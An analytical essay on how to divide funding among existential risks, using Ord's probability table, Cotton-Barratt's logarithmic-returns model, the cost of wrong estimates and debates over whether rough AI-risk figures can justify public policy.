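Ord warns in *The Precipice* that even perfectly accurate probabilities would not settle how to divide money and effort among risks, because they leave out how easy each risk is to reduce and how much other people are already doing about it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who compare causes often estimate the good that one more dollar would do by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more dollar represents, which is large when little has been spent on the problem.

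In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived nearly the same formula from a model of research. If B is the benefit of having a solution a year earlier, z is the total already spent and k measures tractability, an extra dollar is worth kB/z. All existential catastrophes would cause roughly the same loss, so the benefit of preventing one is proportional to its probability p, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to kp/z.

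On Ord's figures, a dollar spent on AI risk does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on nuclear risk if the two risks are equally tractable and past spending on them is equal. The advantage disappears if people have already spent 100 times as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk, or if they have spent ten times as much and AI risk is a tenth as tractable.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives an example in which extra work on a less likely scenario is more valuable, partly because fewer people will work on it. He compared preparing for human-level AI within 20 years with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away, using the median guesses of a few colleagues. They thought the early scenario was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but that work aimed at it would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it required. They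 also thought the later scenario would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. When he assumed instead that early work attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was 1.5 times as valuable.

### The proportionality principle

Ord's rule is that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to each one's share of the total risk. An individual donor should help move the world's spending towards this division, which may mean giving everything to one underfunded risk.

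Ord credits the idea to Cotton-Barratt, whose work on research funding explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources would add about the same benefit. Suppose a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Researchers who solve the easiest first will find about as many problems costing $10,000 to $100,000 as costing $100,000 to $1 million. The second batch costs ten times as much for about the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern if researchers know enough to choose the best value for money first. If they work on everything at once, returns fall somewhat more slowly. In one of his examples, doubling total spending divides the value of the next dollar by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it.

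A single problem of unknown difficulty can follow the same rule in expectation. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of success.

Proportionality follows quickly from logarithmic returns. Let x be the amount spent on each risk, and suppose every doubling removes the same fraction of any risk. Apart from a constant, the value of a division is then

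V = Σ p ln x.

The best division of money is one where moving a dollar from one risk to another gains nothing. If a risk has size p and receives x dollars, an extra dollar on it adds p/x in value. So p/x must be the same for every risk, which means x must be proportional to p. If the risks also differ in tractability, k, then x must be proportional to kp by the same reasoning.

Applying this to Ord's table gives AI about $527 of every $1,000, nuclear war about $5, and asteroids and comets half a cent. Astronomers could hardly run a survey on that share, even of a large budget. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the logarithmic rule can fail near the beginning and end of a field. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a COVID vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a large difference.

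### The critics' complaint about tractability

Four critics of Ord's chapter about comparing risks found that it contains a great deal about importance and almost nothing about tractability. They also traced the proportionality principle to a passage where Cotton-Barratt offers it as a conjecture, without proof. He supposes that people know how much solving each problem is worth but not how hard it is, and suggests that they work on all the problems at once, with resources proportional to the benefits. The derivation above proves the principle for logarithmic returns, but it doesn't address the critics' main complaint that Ord had little basis for treating the risks as equally tractable.

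Some people suspect that AI risk is harder to reduce than the risk from engineered pandemics. Scientists understand diseases fairly well, and most of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen. Ord estimates that the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics. But if AI risk is ten times harder to reduce, pandemics should get more than three times as much effort as AI.

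Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect smaller differences. In his model, tractability is k = p*/ln(y/z), where z is past spending and p* is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. Suppose two problems are equally likely to be solved eventually, but one needs ten times the resources spent so far and the other needs ten million times. The logarithms are 2.3 and 16, so the easier problem is only about seven times as tractable. The argument fails for a problem that may be impossible or that nobody knows how to begin, because p* could then be close to zero. A person who thinks aligning AI with human goals is hopeless should put little effort into it, however large the risk.

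Ord suggests in an endnote that importance and tractability may even be correlated. If a given effort changes the odds of any catastrophe by the same factor, it reduces the probability most for risks near 50%. Halving the odds takes a risk of 1 in 2 down to 1 in 3, a drop of 17 percentage points, while a risk of 1 in 100 drops by only half a point. For small risks, the drop is proportional to the risk, as his principle requires. This is a plausible default, though evidence about particular risks should easily outweigh it.

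Differences in tractability therefore probably don't offset the 100,000-fold gap in risk between AI and asteroids. They could offset the gap between AI and engineered pandemics and, combined with differences in spending, they could also offset the gap between AI and nuclear war.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The same model gives the cost of dividing a budget by estimates that turn out to be wrong. Write P for the sum of the true risks, t for each risk's true share of that sum and s for the share of the budget it receives. The value lost, compared with the best division, is

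P × Σ t ln(t/s).

The sum is called the relative entropy between the true shares and the estimated ones, written D here. It is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. Shrinking a well-divided budget by a fraction c would lose P ln(1/(1 − c)). The two losses are equal when

c = 1 − e^(−D).

Suppose a funder estimates two equally tractable risks at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. She gives the first 100/101 of her budget, about 99%, and the second 1%. If the first risk is really 1 in 100, it should have received 10/11, about 91%, and

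D = (10/11) ln(0.918) + (1/11) ln(9.18) ≈ 0.124.

The loss equals about 12% of the budget. If the first risk is really 1 in 10,000, the ranking is wrong and the second risk should have received 91%. Then

D = (1/11) ln(0.0918) + (10/11) ln(91.8) ≈ 3.89,

and the loss equals about 98% of the budget. Her money does only as much good as a well-divided budget one-fiftieth the size.

A tenfold error therefore does fairly little harm here, but a thousandfold error does severe harm. Even a funder who ranks the risks correctly can lose a lot. If she divides her money between risks estimated at 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, and the first is really only ten times as large as the second, she loses the equivalent of 52% of her budget.

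The direction of the error matters too, because wrongly dismissing a large risk does much more harm than spending too much on a small one. Suppose the first estimate is correct but the second risk, estimated at 1 in 1,000, is really also 1 in 10. The loss is 80% of the budget rather than 98%, but the true risks now add up to 20% instead of 0.11%, so the value lost is about 75 times as large. The logarithm probably exaggerates both losses, since it makes the first few dollars spent on a neglected risk look enormously productive.

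### Decisions that depend on how large a risk is

A donor who will give everything to work on one of several equally tractable and equally funded risks only needs to rank them by size, and a funder who divides a budget only needs the ratios between their sizes. Other decisions depend on a risk's absolute size.

One of these is whether a risk deserves serious attention at all. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the right actions are "not that different" whether the risk from AI is 2% or 10%, and he treats it as a key priority even at 1%. That is reasonable for deciding whether to have a serious programme on AI risk, but it fits badly with his own principle for deciding how large the programme should be. With the rest of his table unchanged, AI's share of the world's effort would be 53% at a risk of 10%, 18% at 2% and 10% at 1%. If the risk is actually 1% and the world allocates its effort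 by Ord's table, the effect is equivalent to losing about a third of the whole budget.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a case for government spending that depends on such a threshold and counts only benefits to people now alive. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war, and get a 17% chance over the next century of a disaster that kills at least five billion people, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They add that their estimates need not be accurate, since it is often enough that a risk exceeds "some low value".

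To see how much error such a case can withstand, suppose a $1 billion programme would remove one-thousandth of that 1% risk for 330 million Americans. It would save 3,300 lives on average, a benefit of $33 billion if the government values each life at $10 million. The programme would still be worthwhile if the risk were ten times lower, and it would break even if the risk were 33 times lower. But the benefit is equally sensitive to the fraction of the risk that the programme removes, so the programme would also only break even if that fraction had been overestimated by a factor of 33.

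Comparing existential risks with causes such as poverty normally requires absolute figures as well. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, describe a way to avoid them. Suppose governments already divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same share of the present population. A philanthropist then needs to know only how much of each loss would last, not how probable each danger is. In standard economic models, a nuclear war that destroyed half the population and half the factories would leave wages and family sizes unchanged, so the population would stay at half of what it would have been. The philanthropist's next dollar would then do as much good preventing such a war as preventing extinction.

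Governments are unlikely to have balanced their spending this well. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far too little on catastrophes by its own standards. Spending on pandemic preparedness reduces the chances of mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks at once, so nobody can say how much a government spends on each.

Ord's thesis that humanity stands at a precipice, an unusually and unsustainably dangerous time, depends most of all on the absolute size of the risk. The table compares three levels of total risk with a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century.

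| Total risk per century | Times the natural risk | Centuries until the chance of survival falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1,700 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 690 |

If the risk were 1 in 100, this century would still be extraordinarily dangerous compared with the past, but humanity would probably have thousands of years to reduce the danger. One of Ord's critics stresses this difference, arguing that engineered pandemics and AI are dangerous enough to deserve more work, but not enough to justify calling this period a precipice. He adds that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so an exaggerated figure could damage the credibility of those who warn of real dangers.

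### The value of halving this century's risk

It seems obvious that halving a large risk must be worth more than halving a small one. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, described a simple model where this is false. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, sets out its assumptions:

- every century that humanity survives has the same value, v;
- every century carries the same risk, r;
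- every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no further value.

The action under consideration lowers the risk only in the present century.

If every century has value v and carries the same existential risk r, a humanity that survives this century lasts an average of 1/r centuries, counting this one, with a total value of v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, so the expected gain is fr × v/r = fv. Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whatever the level of risk. The gain is 0.5v both at a risk of 1 in 6, where halving it adds 8.3 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 6v, and at 1 in 100, where halving it adds 0.5 points to the chance of a future worth 100v.

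In this model, comparing two risks requires only their shares of total risk. If AI accounts for half of all existential risk, halving AI risk is worth a quarter of v whether the total is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. This helps anyone who trusts the ratios in Ord's table more than the absolute figures.

Under other assumptions, the level of risk matters. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%, because survivors of a dangerous century would soon face the same danger again. If the value of each century grows steadily, even a proportional cut is worth more when the risk is lower. Thorstad calculates that removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 0.5v at 20% and 50v at 0.2%. He concludes that, in these models, people who think the risk is high have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

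The conclusion reverses if the danger is temporary, as Ord believes. The table gives the value of halving this century's risk in three cases: under the simple model, if the risk falls to 0.1% per century from the next century on, and if there is a 10% chance that it falls this way and a 90% chance that it stays the same.

| Risk this century | Risk stays constant | Risk falls to 0.1% | 10% chance that it falls |
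|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.5v | 83v | 8.8v |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5v | 5v | 0.95v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

A 10% chance of later safety is enough to make halving the highest risk worth nine times as much as halving a 1-in-100 risk. The constant-risk model applies only if we are nearly certain that no such safety will come, so Thorstad's argument is much weaker against someone who merely thinks it unlikely. But he also argues that the expectation of lasting safety lacks good support, and the results of these calculations depend mostly on that expectation.

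How long an action's effects last also matters. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 combinations of risk and growth in value. The value of reducing risk is finite in all of them, and enormous only under particular assumptions, including that the reduction lasts a long time.

### Whether rough numbers can justify public policy

A private donor can act on a guess and bear the loss if it's wrong, but when a government does so, other people bear the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, has to justify the restriction to the companies and users who lose by it. Past frequencies or a well-tested theory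 could provide that justification. Asteroid estimates have some of both, but Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI extinction have neither. They use two imaginary forecasters to argue that a forecaster's record can't make up for the lack.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions, but they worry about cost-benefit analysis when the stakes are enormous. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Either number could seem to justify very large sacrifices, and nobody can show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

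A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a respectable principle for a liberal state, but it fits AI imperfectly, because a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Allowing the company to go ahead also relies on a contested belief, that the risk is small.

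Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show. If astronomers were certain to deflect every asteroid, the risk would be zero, but that would not be a reason to cancel the deflection programme. Ord's figures have this problem because they already allow for the efforts he expects. With AI it is harder to say what the risk would be without any effort to reduce it, since companies work on making their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

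Shulman and Thornley share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on the value of all possible future generations, because this would justify extreme sacrifices that most citizens would refuse. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which governments already use and which needs to count only the interests of living people. This answers the objection about values but not the one about evidence, since more than half of their 17% comes from Ord's judgement about AI. That objection is much weaker against a programme that would pay for itself at a thirtieth of the estimated risk than against one that would do so only at the full 10%. It is also weaker when the policy costs a little public money than when it forbids people to do something.

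### Spreading effort, broad measures and better estimates

A funder who distrusts her estimates could divide her budget more evenly than they suggest. For the two risks estimated at 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the table gives the loss as a share of the budget.

| Division of the budget | First risk is really 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0% | 12% | 98% |
| 90% and 10% | 7% | under 0.1% | 83% |
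| 75% and 25% | 22% | 8% | 63% |
| 50% and 50% | 47% | 32% | 32% |

Splitting a budget equally between two risks can never lose more than half of it, but that share doesn't measure how much value is lost. An equal split when the first risk is really 1 in 10 loses about 15 times as much value as a 99-to-1 split when that risk is 1 in 10,000.

The value of a division of money changes in direct proportion to each risk's probability, so when the funder is unsure of a probability, she should use the average of its possible values. If her estimate is already that average, her uncertainty about it is no reason to spread the money further. If it is only her most likely value, or she suspects it is too high because she picked the risk that looked largest, she should correct it before dividing the money in proportion. Spreading makes more sense when she is unsure about ethics or method as well as probability.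 Rethink Priorities runs a fund that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

Ord's four critics prefer measures that help against many dangers. They recommend protecting the food, water, medicine and shelter that survivors of any disaster would need, and preserving the knowledge and energy sources they would use to rebuild. These measures could also help against dangers nobody has thought of. The critics suggest that this approach would make it unnecessary to estimate each risk.

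It does so only partly. Suppose such preparations halved the risk in each of the bottom seven rows of Ord's table, from other environmental damage down to exploding stars. Those rows add up to about 0.32%, so the gain would be 0.16 percentage points, the same as reducing AI risk from 10% to 9.84%. Halving the risk from engineered pandemics as well would gain another 1.7 points, ten times as much as the seven rows combined. Stored food would presumably do little against a hostile AI that had taken control. Whether broad measures are the better investment therefore still depends on how large the AI and pandemic risks are.

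A government can fund some broad measures without deciding whether natural or engineered diseases are the greater danger. Protective equipment would help against both, as would prototype vaccines for the viral families most likely to cause pandemics. Shulman and Thornley list these measures among the US government's options.

The critics also complain that Ord doesn't say how to divide effort between reducing the risks and studying them. The logarithmic model gives a rough answer. Suppose the first of two risks is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and the second is known to be 1 in 1,000. A funder who divides her money in proportion to the average size of each risk gives the first 98%. Learning the first risk's true size before spending would be worth at most about 4% of her budget, because both risks are small in the case where her split is badly wrong.

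Now suppose each risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, independently of the other. The averages are the same, so she divides the money equally, but half the time one risk is 100 times the other. Learning the true size of each risk would be worth up to 27% of the budget. Research on the size of the risks is therefore most valuable for uncertain risks with similar averages, such as AI and engineered pandemics, and least valuable for comparing either of them with asteroids. Those figures assume that the research finds the true sizes. After four months of debate in the XPT, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk still differed by a factor of 8, so a funder should expect research to leave much of the uncertainty unresolved.
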